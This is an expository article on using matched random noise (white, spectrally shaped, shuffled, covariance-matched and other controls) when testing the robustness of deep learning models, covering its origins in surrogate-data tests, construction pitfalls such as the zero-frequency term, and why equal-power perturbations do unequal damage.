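# Matched random noise as a control when testing the robustness of deep learning models

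## What does a matched noise control test?

In research on the robustness of deep learning models, a matched noise control tests whether a model fails because of the pattern of a change or only because of its size. A researcher deliberately changes the model or its input and finds that the model fails. If size alone caused the failure, almost any change that large would have done the same. The researcher therefore repeats the test with random noise of the same size and compares the damage.

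A structured perturbation is a deliberate change produced by a rule or an optimisation, not by chance. Its matched control is a random change that shares stated properties with it but lacks the property being tested. The term "matched" therefore means little unless the reader knows which properties the researcher matched. Researchers usually match size, and the next most common choice is the frequency spectrum.

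### Inputs, activations and weights

A deep learning model turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every image, while the activations depend on the image.

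A researcher can introduce a perturbation at any of these points. Perturbing an input means adding a small array of numbers to the image before the model receives it. Perturbing activations means running the model up to some layer, adding a vector to that layer's activations, and then running the remaining layers. Perturbing weights changes the model itself, so a single change applies to every input the model then processes.

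Even at one of these points, "noise" can refer to quite different operations. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares damaged language models with people who have aphasia (a loss of language, usually after a stroke). It uses multiplicative Gaussian noise, which shifts every weight by a random amount in proportion to the weight's value. Performance then declines gradually as the noise grows. The paper contrasts this with pruning, which removes connections, and with setting activations to zero, which tends to produce catastrophic failure. So a sensible control has to match the operation as well as the amount. If a researcher zeroes activations, additive noise would be a poor control, and zeroing randomly chosen activations would be a better one.

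### Size, spectrum and phase

The perturbation is a list of n numbers, δ₁ to δₙ. Its power is the sum of their squares, δ₁² + … + δₙ², and its L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the power. Two perturbations therefore have equal power exactly when they have equal L2 norms, although doubling every entry doubles the norm and quadruples the power. Work on images often uses the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is calculated by dividing the power by n before taking the square root. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, has 784 entries. If the root-mean-square change is 0.06, the power is 784 × 0.06², about 2.8, and the L2 norm is about 1.7.

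The signal-to-noise ratio compares that power with the power of the signal, which is whatever the researcher perturbed. At a ratio of 100, or 20 decibels, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power and a tenth of its norm. The ratio is useful for weights because the weight arrays within one model can differ greatly in scale. Some researchers instead use the max norm, which is the largest change to any single entry, and the two measures can give very different results. Changing one pixel by 0.25 and changing all 784 by 0.25 have the same max norm, but the second change has 784 times the power.

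These figures don't measure how the change is arranged. A Fourier transform rewrites an ordered list of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, each with a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. The frequency spectrum is the power of the wave at each frequency, and with the right scaling these powers add up to the total power of the list. A sharp click and a steady hiss can have the same flat spectrum. The waves in the click all crest at one instant and cancel at all other times, while those in the hiss crest at random times. Two signals can therefore have the same size and spectrum but look nothing alike because of phase alone.

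This assumes that the order of the numbers is meaningful, as it is for pixels and sound samples. That assumption is harder to justify for weights. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) cautions that the fast Fourier transform assumes periodicity, which the weight arrays of AlphaFold2, a model that predicts protein structures, do not naturally have.

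### Three possible results

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of a set of test images correctly, but accuracy drops to 40% when a researcher adds a faint, blurred ring to every image. The ring's pattern may have caused the drop, or any change of that size may have the same effect. To check, the researcher replaces the ring with random noise of equal power and runs the same images again.

If accuracy under the noise is 88%, the ring lowered accuracy by 50 points and an equal quantity of noise lowered it by 2, so the damage depends on the pattern, and the classifier has a specific fragility. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. They tested neural operators, which are networks that stand in for slow physical simulations. Their models predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 input values. A search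 found changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs that raised the prediction error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. Random perturbations of equal magnitude almost never succeeded, so Roy and colleagues call the vulnerabilities structural.

Suppose instead that the noise brings accuracy to 41%. Then the ring is incidental, because nearly any change of that size would have broken the classifier. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result, although the outcome was a kind of error rather than a loss of accuracy. Perturbing language model units selected by a localiser test produced naming errors that matched those of people with aphasia, but perturbing random subsets of equal size gave an equivalent match. The choice of units therefore does not explain the match in the aggregate, and the paper leaves open whether differences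 would appear for individual patients.

If the noise instead lowers accuracy to 15%, the ring has done less harm than the noise, which suggests that the classifier tolerates changes in the ring's direction. Without the control, the researcher would have published the drop from 90% to 40% as evidence of a special weakness to rings, the opposite of what the comparison suggests. Mehta's tests on AlphaFold2 include a similar case. Applying the structured change to the first five blocks left the predicted protein within 1 ångström of the reference structure, while one sample of equal-power white noise put it 14 ångströms away (another did almost no harm).

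Real results often fall in between. If the noise gives 65%, half of the 50 lost points look generic and the other half are specific to the ring. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, measured such a split. It applied displacements of fixed norm and varied only their angle θ to a direction that helps. The benefit D was roughly a·cos θ + b, with a between 0.09 and 0.14 and b about −0.055. The constant b is the harm done by any displacement of that length, whatever its direction. On these figures, a displacement needed a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.6 before it did more good than harm. The line fits loosely in places (R² ranged from 0.64 to 0.90), so it is better read as a rough description of how the two parts combine than as a law.

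Accuracy varies between random noise draws, so the ring's accuracy should be compared with the spread across several draws. The ring and the noise can also give equal accuracy because the perturbation is so large that the classifier is only guessing, and neither can lower accuracy further.

### What white noise and shaped noise exclude

White noise consists of independent random values with equal expected power at every frequency. White noise matched to the ring's power has the same size but none of the ring's layout. If the ring does much more harm, size alone cannot be the reason. The comparison cannot show which other difference is responsible, because the ring differs from white noise in more than one respect. The ring has soft edges, so most of its power is at low frequencies, whereas white noise looks like fine static. Perhaps any coarse change in brightness would ruin this classifier's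 performance, while static has little effect.

Spectrally shaped noise addresses that possibility. It has the ring's power at each frequency but random phases, so it looks like faint clouds that are as coarse as the ring but contain no ring. Suppose white noise leaves accuracy at 88%. If the clouds lower it to 43%, coarse changes in general cause the failure, and a researcher who tested only white noise would have wrongly attributed it to the ring itself. If the clouds leave accuracy at 86%, frequency content alone doesn't explain the failure, which depends on where the features fall and how they line up with the image. This control doesn't work for very simple patterns such as evenly spaced stripes, which are a single wave, so a random phase only shifts them sideways.

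Researchers can match the control to the real intervention on more properties. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests contrastive activation addition, which steers a language model by adding to its activations a vector computed from contrasting examples. One control is a random vector of the same norm, which rules out magnitude alone as the explanation. Another repeats the computation on the same examples with shuffled labels. The strictest control matches disturbance instead of norm, using vectors that change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. The steering vector shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the shifts from all three controls were near zero. These results suggest that the vector's direction matters but don't explain why, and the paper does not conclude that the vector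 is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

### Where the idea came from

Physicists had worked out much of this reasoning for time series by the early 1990s. Researchers were using algorithms to estimate the dimension of an underlying chaotic system from short, noisy records. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) warned that autocorrelation, the tendency of each value to resemble its predecessors, could make these algorithms indicate chaos where there was none. The paper proposed comparing the real series with surrogate data, which are artificial series that share the original's mean, variance and possibly Fourier spectrum but are otherwise random. The analyst computes the same statistic for the real series and for every surrogate, then divides the distance between the real value and the mean of the surrogate values by the standard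 deviation of the surrogate values. The paper described the surrogates as, among other things, a "benchmark, or control experiment".

Theiler and colleagues arranged their null hypotheses in a hierarchy. The lowest level is independent noise, which an analyst can produce by shuffling the order of the data. A higher level is noise with the same spectrum as the data, which they made by randomising phases, a method they credit to Osborne and colleagues. White noise and spectrally shaped noise correspond to these two levels. A matched noise control replaces only the perturbation, whereas a surrogate replaces the whole data set.

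One of their tests shows why caution is needed when a control gives the same result as the real data. They took a very densely sampled series from the Mackey–Glass equation, which is chaotic at the settings they chose. The estimated dimension settled at a low value, as it should, but so did the dimension of the surrogates, and the test found no evidence of nonlinearity. When they sampled at intervals 30 times longer and used a better estimator, the series differed greatly from its surrogates. The first measurement had been too poor to detect the structure in the series. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, later reviewed further limitations found in practice.

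Researchers have compared adversarial examples, inputs with a small change that makes a model err, with random noise from the start. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change, by L2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. On three small networks for handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) produced an error rate of 100%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, compared with 2.0% to 2.1% on untouched digits. The noise matched the adversarial changes only on average, because its level was the same for all images, but this is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. When they raised the noise's standard deviation to 1, the digits were hardly readable, but 51% still received the right label.

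*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the control to test training on attacked images. The attack adds or subtracts a fixed amount ε at every pixel, choosing the signs that raise the model's error. Choosing the signs at random therefore gives noise with the same power and max norm, a closer match than the previous year's control. Training on attacked images cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random ±ε noise left it at 86.2%, and training on noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, which has a third of the power, left it at 90.4%. Since noise of the same magnitude gave almost no protection, the protection came from the choice of signs.

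*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) added Gaussian noise to images that already fooled a network. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to move the images completely away from the wrong label. Ordinary images withstood Gaussian noise remarkably well, but the paper points out that this does not guarantee robustness to adversarial changes. *NoiseCAM* (2023) explicitly matches the noise to the adversarial perturbation. It generates Gaussian noise with the same mean, standard deviation and array shape, so the two have equal power on average.

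## How are matched white noise and spectrally shaped noise made?

To make either kind of noise, the researcher first computes the structured perturbation, which is the changed array minus the original. For weights, the researcher subtracts separately for each tensor (an array with any number of axes, such as a list or a matrix). The researcher needs the perturbation's power, and for shaped noise also its spectrum, before drawing any random numbers.

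Mehta gives pseudocode for both controls. In the AlphaFold2 tests, the structured change is scaled Gaussian convolution (SGC), which replaces each weight tensor W with λ·G(W). G is a slight blur that averages each weight with its neighbours in the tensor, and λ is a factor below one. At the main setting, λ is 0.75 and the central entry has a coefficient of 0.992 in the average. Because the blur is so slight, the perturbation ΔW = λ·G(W) − W is close to −0.25W, and the scaling accounts for more than 99% of the perturbation's power. The matched noise in each tensor therefore has about a quarter of the norm of the weights, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 16 in power.

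### White noise

1. Compute the structured perturbation δ = x′ − x, where x is the original array and x′ the changed one.
2. Compute its power, P = δ₁² + … + δₙ².
3. Draw n independent values η₁, …, ηₙ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance P/n.
4. Add them to the original array and run the model on x + η.

The expected square of a zero-mean Gaussian value is its variance, so n values with variance P/n have an expected power of n × P/n = P. If a structured change to 256 weights has a power of 4, the noise has a variance of 4/256 and a standard deviation of 0.125. To test other doses, the researcher multiplies P by a factor κ. Mehta used factors of 0.5, 1 and 2.

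This procedure matches the power only on average. The power of a single draw is P/n times a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom, so it has mean P and standard deviation P·√(2/n). The standard deviation is about 9% of P for 256 entries and 0.14% for a million. In the example, about 95% of draws have a power between 3.3 and 4.7.

To give every draw a power of exactly P, the researcher multiplies each of its values by √(P/Σηⱼ²) after drawing the noise. A Gaussian draw favours no direction, so the result is a vector of fixed length that points in a uniformly random direction. Its entries are no longer independent, but for large n this hardly matters. Because all the draws have the same power, any difference in the damage they do must come from their direction rather than their size.

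According to Mehta's main text, the noise has the same power as the structured change in every tensor, but the supplement specifies that this holds in expectation, not for each draw. The difference is negligible for a large matrix, but for a vector of 128 entries, the noise power varies by about 12% from draw to draw.

Pixel brightness in an image has to stay between 0 and 1, so software usually clips any value that the noise pushes out of range. Clipping reduces the noise's power, so researchers should measure that power in the clipped image that the model receives.

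### Matching per tensor or over the whole model

A change to a model's weights usually affects many tensors at once. AlphaFold2's Evoformer, the part that SGC perturbs, has 48 blocks with 93 weight tensors each. The researcher can compute P and n separately for each tensor, or add up the power over the whole model and spread it evenly over all the weights.

Spreading the noise power evenly over all the weights can badly distort the comparison. Suppose a model has one matrix of 1,000,000 weights and two vectors of 100 weights each. The structured change moves every weight in the matrix by 0.01, every weight in the first vector by 0.1 and every weight in the second by 0.001, so the powers are 100, 1 and 0.0001. Matching over the whole model gives every weight noise with a variance of about 0.0001, so each vector receives a power of about 0.01. That is a hundredth of the structured power in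 the first vector and a hundred times the structured power in the second. The total powers match, but if the model fails under the noise, the cause may be the noise in the second vector, which the structured change barely altered.

Mehta matches per tensor for this reason, arguing that global matching would over-perturb small tensors because tensor sizes in a block span three orders of magnitude. However, global matching gives a tensor too much noise when its mean squared change per entry is below the model's average, and too little when it is above, regardless of how many entries the tensor has.

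A drawback of per-tensor matching is that the control also copies how the structured change divides its power among the tensors. If this division causes the harm (for example, because most of the power falls on one sensitive layer), per-tensor noise will do similar harm, and the structured change will seem no more harmful than random noise. Adding a control matched over the whole model would show whether the harm comes from the division or just from the total power.

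### Spectrally shaped noise

In the steps below, the entries run from 0 to n − 1, and i is the square root of −1.

1. Take the Fourier transform, Dₖ = (1/√n) Σⱼ δⱼ e^(2πijk/n), for k = 0, …, n − 1. Each Dₖ is a complex number. Its magnitude |Dₖ| is the strength of wave k, and its angle is the phase.
2. Keep the magnitudes and discard the angles.
3. Draw new angles θₖ at random between 0 and 2π, subject to the symmetry described below.
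4. Transform back: ηⱼ = (1/√n) Σₖ |Dₖ| e^(iθₖ) e^(−2πijk/n).

With this scaling, Σδⱼ² = Σ|Dₖ|² by Parseval's theorem. The magnitudes have not changed, so the noise has power P on every draw and needs no rescaling, but only if the researcher preserves the symmetry.

The noise must consist of real numbers, as the perturbation does. For a real list, Dₙ₋ₖ has the same magnitude as Dₖ and the opposite angle. *Random fields for texture synthesis* (Galerne, 2022) states the same rule for images. The imaginary parts of waves k and n − k then cancel. The researcher therefore draws an angle for one wave in each pair and gives the other wave the negative of that angle. If all n angles were independent, the noise would generally be complex and could not be added to an image.

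Wave 0, the constant part of the list, is proportional to the mean and has no partner. When n is even, wave n/2, whose entries alternate between plus and minus, has no partner either. These two terms must be real, so their angle can only be 0 or π, which means only their sign can change. A list of eight numbers therefore has three free angles and two free signs.

Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, give an equivalent method that avoids enforcing the symmetry of the angles separately. The researcher draws ordinary white noise, takes its Fourier transform, replaces the magnitudes with |Dₖ| and transforms back. Because the white noise is real-valued, its angles already have the required symmetry for any number of axes.

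A similar method multiplies the transform of the white noise by the spectrum of the perturbation instead of replacing the noise's magnitudes. Desolneux, Moisan and Ronsin (2012), in *Représentation parcimonieuse des textures à phase aléatoire*, describe both methods for making textures from a sample image. Galerne, Gousseau and Morel, in *Random phase textures*, show that the two methods give different random processes, although the textures look alike. The difference can matter for a control because replacing the magnitudes matches the spectrum in every draw, while multiplication matches it only on average. If the perturbation's power is spread evenly over 50 pairs of waves, multiplication makes the total power vary by about 14% between draws, regardless of the number of pixels in the image.

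The Fourier transform also treats the list as one period of a repeating signal, so the last entry is next to the first. In their later review, Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of a smooth simulated series of 1,500 points whose ends did not match. The jump between the ends accounted for only 0.45% of the power, but randomising the phases spread it from one place across the whole surrogate as small, rapid fluctuations. They avoided this by using only a stretch of 1,350 points whose ends matched. An image perturbation that is much brighter at its left edge than at its right would have the same problem. Shaped noise made from it would contain fine grain that the original lacks, and a model sensitive to fine grain might fail for that reason alone.

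### The zero frequency

Most software has a special inverse transform for real data that takes only half of the spectrum, from wave 0 to wave n/2, and fills in the rest by symmetry. The output is always real, which hides the mistake of giving wave 0 a random angle. In the machine learning library PyTorch, *torch.fft.irfft* always ignores any imaginary part of the wave 0 term, according to its documentation. The numerical library NumPy likewise treats the wave n/2 term as purely real when the length is even.

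A vector of eight entries, all equal to −0.25, has power 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5. Since the vector is constant, wave 0 contains all of the power. Without the factor 1/√n, the zero-frequency term is the sum of the entries, −2, with magnitude 2. If the code gives this term a random angle θ, it becomes 2·e^(iθ). The inverse transform drops the imaginary part, leaving 2·cos θ, and dividing by eight gives a vector whose entries all equal 0.25·cos θ.

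The power is now 0.5·cos²θ. At 60° it is 0.125, a quarter of what it should be, and at 90° it is zero. On average half the power is lost, and a third of all draws keep less than a quarter of it. The result also isn't noise in any useful sense, because it is still a constant vector, and an angle of 180° returns the structured perturbation itself.

Mehta's pseudocode randomises the zero frequency along with everything else, on the grounds that its coefficient is negligible relative to the bulk of the power. This is plausible for a large matrix in which positive and negative weights balance, but it cannot be right for a vector whose entries are nearly equal. Such vectors are common in deep learning. Many networks rescale their activations with a learned vector of multipliers that start at 1, and multiplying by 0.75 lowers any multiplier still close to 1 by about 0.25, as in the example. Parseval's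 theorem does not guarantee equal norms for such a vector, contrary to the supplement. How much this matters for AlphaFold2 depends on how many of its tensors are like this and how strongly the prediction depends on them.

Matrices can lose some power even when their mean is zero. With two axes, the half-spectrum is a matrix, and its first column (and its last, if the length is even) contains pairs of waves that must mirror each other. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.fft.irfftn*, which handles several axes, has the same warning about imaginary parts. If the code draws an independent angle for every coefficient, as Mehta's does, the inverse transform discards half the power in those columns on average. For a matrix with a flat spectrum and 128 columns, the loss is less than 1% of the total power, so it is a much smaller problem than the constant vectors.

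Taking the angles from real white noise fixes the power in both cases, but it can't make the constant vector random. The output would be −0.25 or +0.25 throughout, so the control would either repeat the structured perturbation or flip its sign. A researcher can use white noise for such tensors instead. For tensors with a moderate mean, the researcher can also leave wave 0 unchanged and randomise the rest. The control then keeps the average shift, which the researcher should report. In each case, it is worth checking the power of the finished noise against P.

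### When a Fourier spectrum means something

Shaped noise is easy to interpret for images and sound because the order of their entries is meaningful. It keeps the original's mixture of coarse and fine variation but loses edges, outlines and anything else that depends on how the component waves line up.

Some patterns lose little when their phases are randomised. In *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011) create new textures from a sample image by randomising its phases. The method reproduces textures that are fully characterised by their Fourier magnitudes. If the structured perturbation is such a texture, the shaped noise is another sample of the same texture, and equal damage from the two would be unsurprising.

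The order of the rows and columns in a weight matrix is usually arbitrary, but it affects the spectrum. Suppose the weights from one input to eight hidden units are (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). The slowest wave contains 85% of the power. Renumbering the units can change the order to (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), and the fastest wave then contains all the power. The network still computes the same function as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Noise shaped to match the spectrum of the weights can therefore differ between two networks that behave identically.

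Mehta concedes part of this by describing the spectral control as a test of sensitivity to phase structure rather than to general spectral properties. But the objection about order applies to phases too, since renumbering the units changes them as much as it changes the spectrum. It also applies to the blur in SGC, which averages weights that may be neighbours only by accident. And if neighbouring weights are unrelated, the spectrum is roughly flat apart from random fluctuation, so shaped noise is not very different from white noise.

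In some arrays, order is meaningful along only some of the axes. In the small filters of an image network, it is meaningful along the spatial axes but not the channel axes. In a language model's activations, the order of the words is meaningful, but the order of the entries within each activation vector generally isn't. For such arrays, a transform along only the axes with a meaningful order is easier to defend than one along every axis.

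For an ordinary weight matrix, a researcher could instead match the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Renumbering the units doesn't change these values. Multiplying the matrix of singular values on each side by a random rotation gives noise with the same singular values as the weight matrix, and therefore the same power, but unrelated directions.

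### Further controls

White noise and shaped noise both spread their power evenly over the array, regardless of where the structured change was concentrated. If the ring from the earlier example covers only one corner of the image, the clouds that replace it still cover the whole frame. Giving each entry of the structured change a random sign avoids this because each entry keeps its magnitude. The random ±ε noise of Goodfellow and colleagues was a control of this type. Flipping all the signs together is a much closer control, and for SGC it would mean multiplying the weights by about 1.25 instead of 0.75.

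Researchers can also remove the component of the random noise that lies along the structured perturbation δ. Starting from white noise g, they compute g − (g·δ/P)·δ, where g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and rescale the result to power P. Removing this component changes little in high dimensions, because the cosine between two random directions with n entries is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 256 entries and 0.001 for a million. The step is most useful for short vectors, or when the noise comes from a distribution that makes some directions more likely than others.

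Across many inputs, activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, so white noise mostly moves them in directions where they normally vary little. To correct for this with covariance-matched noise, the researcher estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, draws white noise z of unit variance and rescales Lz to the required norm.

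Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reach nearly the same result without estimating a covariance. Each of their structured directions is the average difference in activations across at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For the control, they averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations and rescaled the result to unit length. These differences inherit the covariance of the activations but lack a shared concept, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider them their most stringent baseline.

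In the same experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also control size by rotating the activation a by an angle α towards the chosen direction. They use a(α) = cos α·a + sin α·‖a‖·u, where u is the unit vector along the part of that direction perpendicular to a. The activation keeps its length, and a given angle produces the same displacement, 2‖a‖·sin(α/2), in every direction. If they added vectors of equal norm instead, some would make the activation longer and others would make it shorter.

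Even noise matched in this way can differ in its effect on the output. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the difference between a language model's internal states for a question and for a reworded version of it, at the start and end of a span of a few layers. They split the later difference into a part along the earlier one and a part perpendicular to it. A short proof shows that fixing the lengths of both parts does not determine the effect on the output, because the perpendicular part can point towards a higher score or, reversed, towards a lower one. Their controls include "donor" directions, taken from other questions with the same correct answer letter and matched in the norm of the update and the norm of the resulting activation. A donor direction keeps whatever information it holds about the answer letter but loses what is particular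 to the original question.

The last property to control is the distribution of values. Shaped noise is a sum of many waves with random phases, so its values tend towards a Gaussian distribution whatever the original values were. For example, if a perturbation changes each of 784 pixels by plus or minus 0.1, shaped noise with the same power would have a largest change of roughly 0.3. If the model is sensitive to a few large values, they could make the noise more damaging than the original perturbation.

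Schreiber and Schmitz solved this problem for time series in 1996 with an iterative method. They store the original's sorted values and Fourier magnitudes, shuffle the values at random, and then alternate between two steps. The first step takes the Fourier transform of the series, replaces its magnitudes with the stored ones, keeps the phases, and transforms back. This corrects the spectrum but changes the values, so the second step replaces the smallest entry with the smallest stored value, the next smallest with the next, and so on. Restoring the values disturbs the spectrum slightly, so they repeat both steps until the order of the values stops changing or the spectrum is close enough. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) still presents this method as better at preserving the spectrum than the older amplitude-adjusted method of Theiler and colleagues, which restores the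 values only once.

Schreiber and Schmitz ran 300 tests on simulated series for which a correct test should give a false alarm 5% of the time. The older method gave false alarms in 66% of them because its surrogates had a flatter spectrum than the data. The new method reached the correct rate after about seven rounds. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* describes the TISEAN software, which returns the output of the last two stages of the loop, one with the exact magnitudes and the other with the exact values. Both have the correct power, so a researcher can choose the property that matters more.

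The loop doesn't guarantee random phases. Schreiber and Schmitz had already warned that it might converge only by adjusting the phases in a nontrivial way. Using data from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, Räth and Monetti (2008) then found in *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* that both the older and the iterated method can produce surrogates with correlated phases. A control with such correlations may retain some of the structure it was supposed to destroy. The advice in the title of another paper, *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*, also applies to noise perturbations, whose power, spectrum and values are worth measuring before running the model on them.

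| Control | How to make it | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Draw Gaussian values with variance P/n | Power | Spectrum, phases, values and location |
| Spectrally shaped noise | Randomise the phases of δ | Power and spectrum | Phase alignment, values and location |
| Shuffled entries | Put the entries of δ in random order | Power and every value | Spectrum, phases and location |
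| Random signs | Multiply each entry of δ by +1 or −1 at random | Power and the size of the change at every entry | The pattern of signs, and with it the spectrum |
| Flipped sign | Use −δ | Power, spectrum, location and the line along which the change lies | Which way the change points along that line |
| Orthogonal random direction | Remove the part of a random vector that lies along δ, then rescale | Power | Any overlap with δ |
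| Covariance-matched noise | Draw Lz with LLᵀ = Σ, then rescale | Power and the directions in which activations usually vary | The particular direction of δ |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | Average the differences over random pairs, then rescale | Power and, approximately, the covariance of activations | The concept that the matched pairs shared |
| Iterated surrogates | Alternate between restoring the spectrum and restoring the values | Power, every value and, closely, the spectrum | Location and most phase alignment |

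## Why do perturbations of equal power do unequal damage?

Two perturbations of equal power have the same length but can point in different directions. A trained model responds much more strongly to some directions than to others, and a random direction in a large array is almost always nearly perpendicular to the sensitive ones. White noise therefore usually does little damage for its size. The amount of damage depends on the number of dimensions and is easiest to calculate for a linear score.

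### A linear score

Suppose a classifier computes s = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. It assigns one label when s is positive and the other when s is negative. A perturbation of length ε changes s by ε‖w‖cos θ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and θ is the angle between the perturbation and w. The change is largest, at ε‖w‖, when the perturbation points along w.

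If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one points along w, then cos θ for a random perturbation is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same expected value, which must be 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, so a random perturbation typically shifts the score by about ε‖w‖/√d, as often up as down. At equal power, the perturbation along w shifts the score √d times as far.

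A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, so √d is about 388. Suppose the entries run from 0 to 1 and the image lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary where the label changes. A perturbation of length 1 along w reaches the boundary with a root-mean-square change of 0.0026 per entry, about two-thirds of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Random noise of the same length typically covers 1/388 of the distance. The noise needs a length of 388 for its typical shift to equal the whole distance. That is a root-mean-square change of 1 per entry, the full range from black to white. Only about 16% of draws at that length would change the label, because half move the image away from the boundary and many of the others fall short of it.

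The factor of 388 doesn't require any flaw in the classifier. It appears for every w, including one chosen at random.

### Curved boundaries and subspaces

The boundaries between a deep network's labels are curved, so the result for linear classifiers may not hold. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that it does hold if the boundaries are flat enough. They compare two distances from an input. The first, r, is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The second is the distance to the nearest point with a different label, in either direction along a random line through the input.

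They also treat an intermediate case, which they call semi-random noise. They pick m random directions and search all combinations of them for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. By the same symmetry argument, the best direction in this m-dimensional subspace has a cosine of about √(m/d) with w, so the distance to the boundary is about r√(d/m). This gives the earlier r√d when m = 1 and r when m = d. If m is 1% of d, the distance is 10r, compared with 388r for a single random direction in the image example.

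Suppose a researcher builds a structured perturbation from 20 patterns and adjusts their strengths to do the most damage. The perturbation will typically shift a linear score about √20, or 4.5, times as far as a single noise draw of equal power, even if all 20 patterns are random.

For linear classifiers, the proof gives upper and lower bounds on the distance, with constants that don't depend on d. When the proof's error parameter δ is 0.05 and m is at least 250, the bounds put the distance within about 15% of r√(d/m). For a single random direction with the same δ, the range is much wider, from 0.31 to 33 times r√d, because one direction can happen to run almost parallel to the boundary. With two labels, these bounds hold with a probability of at least 70%.

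For curved boundaries, the theorem also requires the curvature to be small. A perturbation in a random direction has to travel about r√d to reach a flat boundary, and nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary that bends like a sphere of radius R departs from a flat one by about (r√d)²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than r·d/2. The theorem's condition is stricter than this estimate. In the image example, again with δ = 0.05, R has to be about 7,000 times r for a subspace of 150 dimensions, and several hundred million times r for one random direction.

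Fawzi and colleagues measured distances close to the predicted r√(d/m). On four combinations of network and data set, with 1,000 test images each and m between d/100 and d/4, the average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. These averages don't cover single random directions. For the largest images, they estimated the boundary's curvature from two-dimensional slices, and the estimate met the theorem's condition at m = d/1,000. They caution that the theorem uses a different measure of curvature.

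They also built a structured perturbation from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These copies spanned a subspace with one dimension for every 228 in the image. The subspace was not random, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but they still found an imperceptible combination of the words that changed the label of a flower pot image from "potflower" to "pineapple".

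### Weights at a minimum of the loss

A similar argument applies to weights. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures a model's errors. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by approximately ½δᵀHδ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the d weights. It has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector.

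A step of length ε along eigenvector i raises the loss by ½ε²λᵢ, so the worst step raises it by ½ε²λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. A random step of the same length has an expected squared component of ε²/d along each of the d eigenvectors. Its expected rise is therefore ½ε²·tr(H)/d, where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the expected damage from random noise depends on the average curvature rather than the maximum.

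Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 50 along 100 eigenvectors and 0.001 along all the others. The trace is about 6,000, so the average curvature is about 0.006. A step of length 0.2 along one of the 100 high-curvature directions raises the loss by ½ × 0.04 × 50 = 1. A random step of the same length raises it by ½ × 0.04 × 0.006 = 0.00012 on average, about 8,300 times less. To raise the loss by 1, the random step would have to be about 91 times as long, and the quadratic approximation might not hold at that length.

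The ratio of the worst rise to the average rise, λmax·d/tr(H), depends on how unevenly the curvature is distributed. The ratio is 1 if the loss curves equally in all directions and d if it curves in only one. The distribution also affects how much the damage varies between draws. In the example, 100 steep directions contribute and the rise varies by about 12%. If the loss curved in only one direction, the standard deviation of the rise would be 1.4 times its mean, so some draws would do several times the average damage and many would do almost none.

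The maximum and average curvature can both change during training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. The eigenvalues were high after the first update and then dropped sharply. Over the same period, the loss curve widened along a fixed random direction. Noise of a given power can therefore be a much more severe test for an early checkpoint than for a later one. The quadratic formula also assumes that the weights are near a minimum, which Zhou and colleagues assume only for the late phase of training. Away from a minimum, the slope adds a term to the change in loss. For random noise, this term is typically √d times smaller than for a step of the same size straight up the slope.

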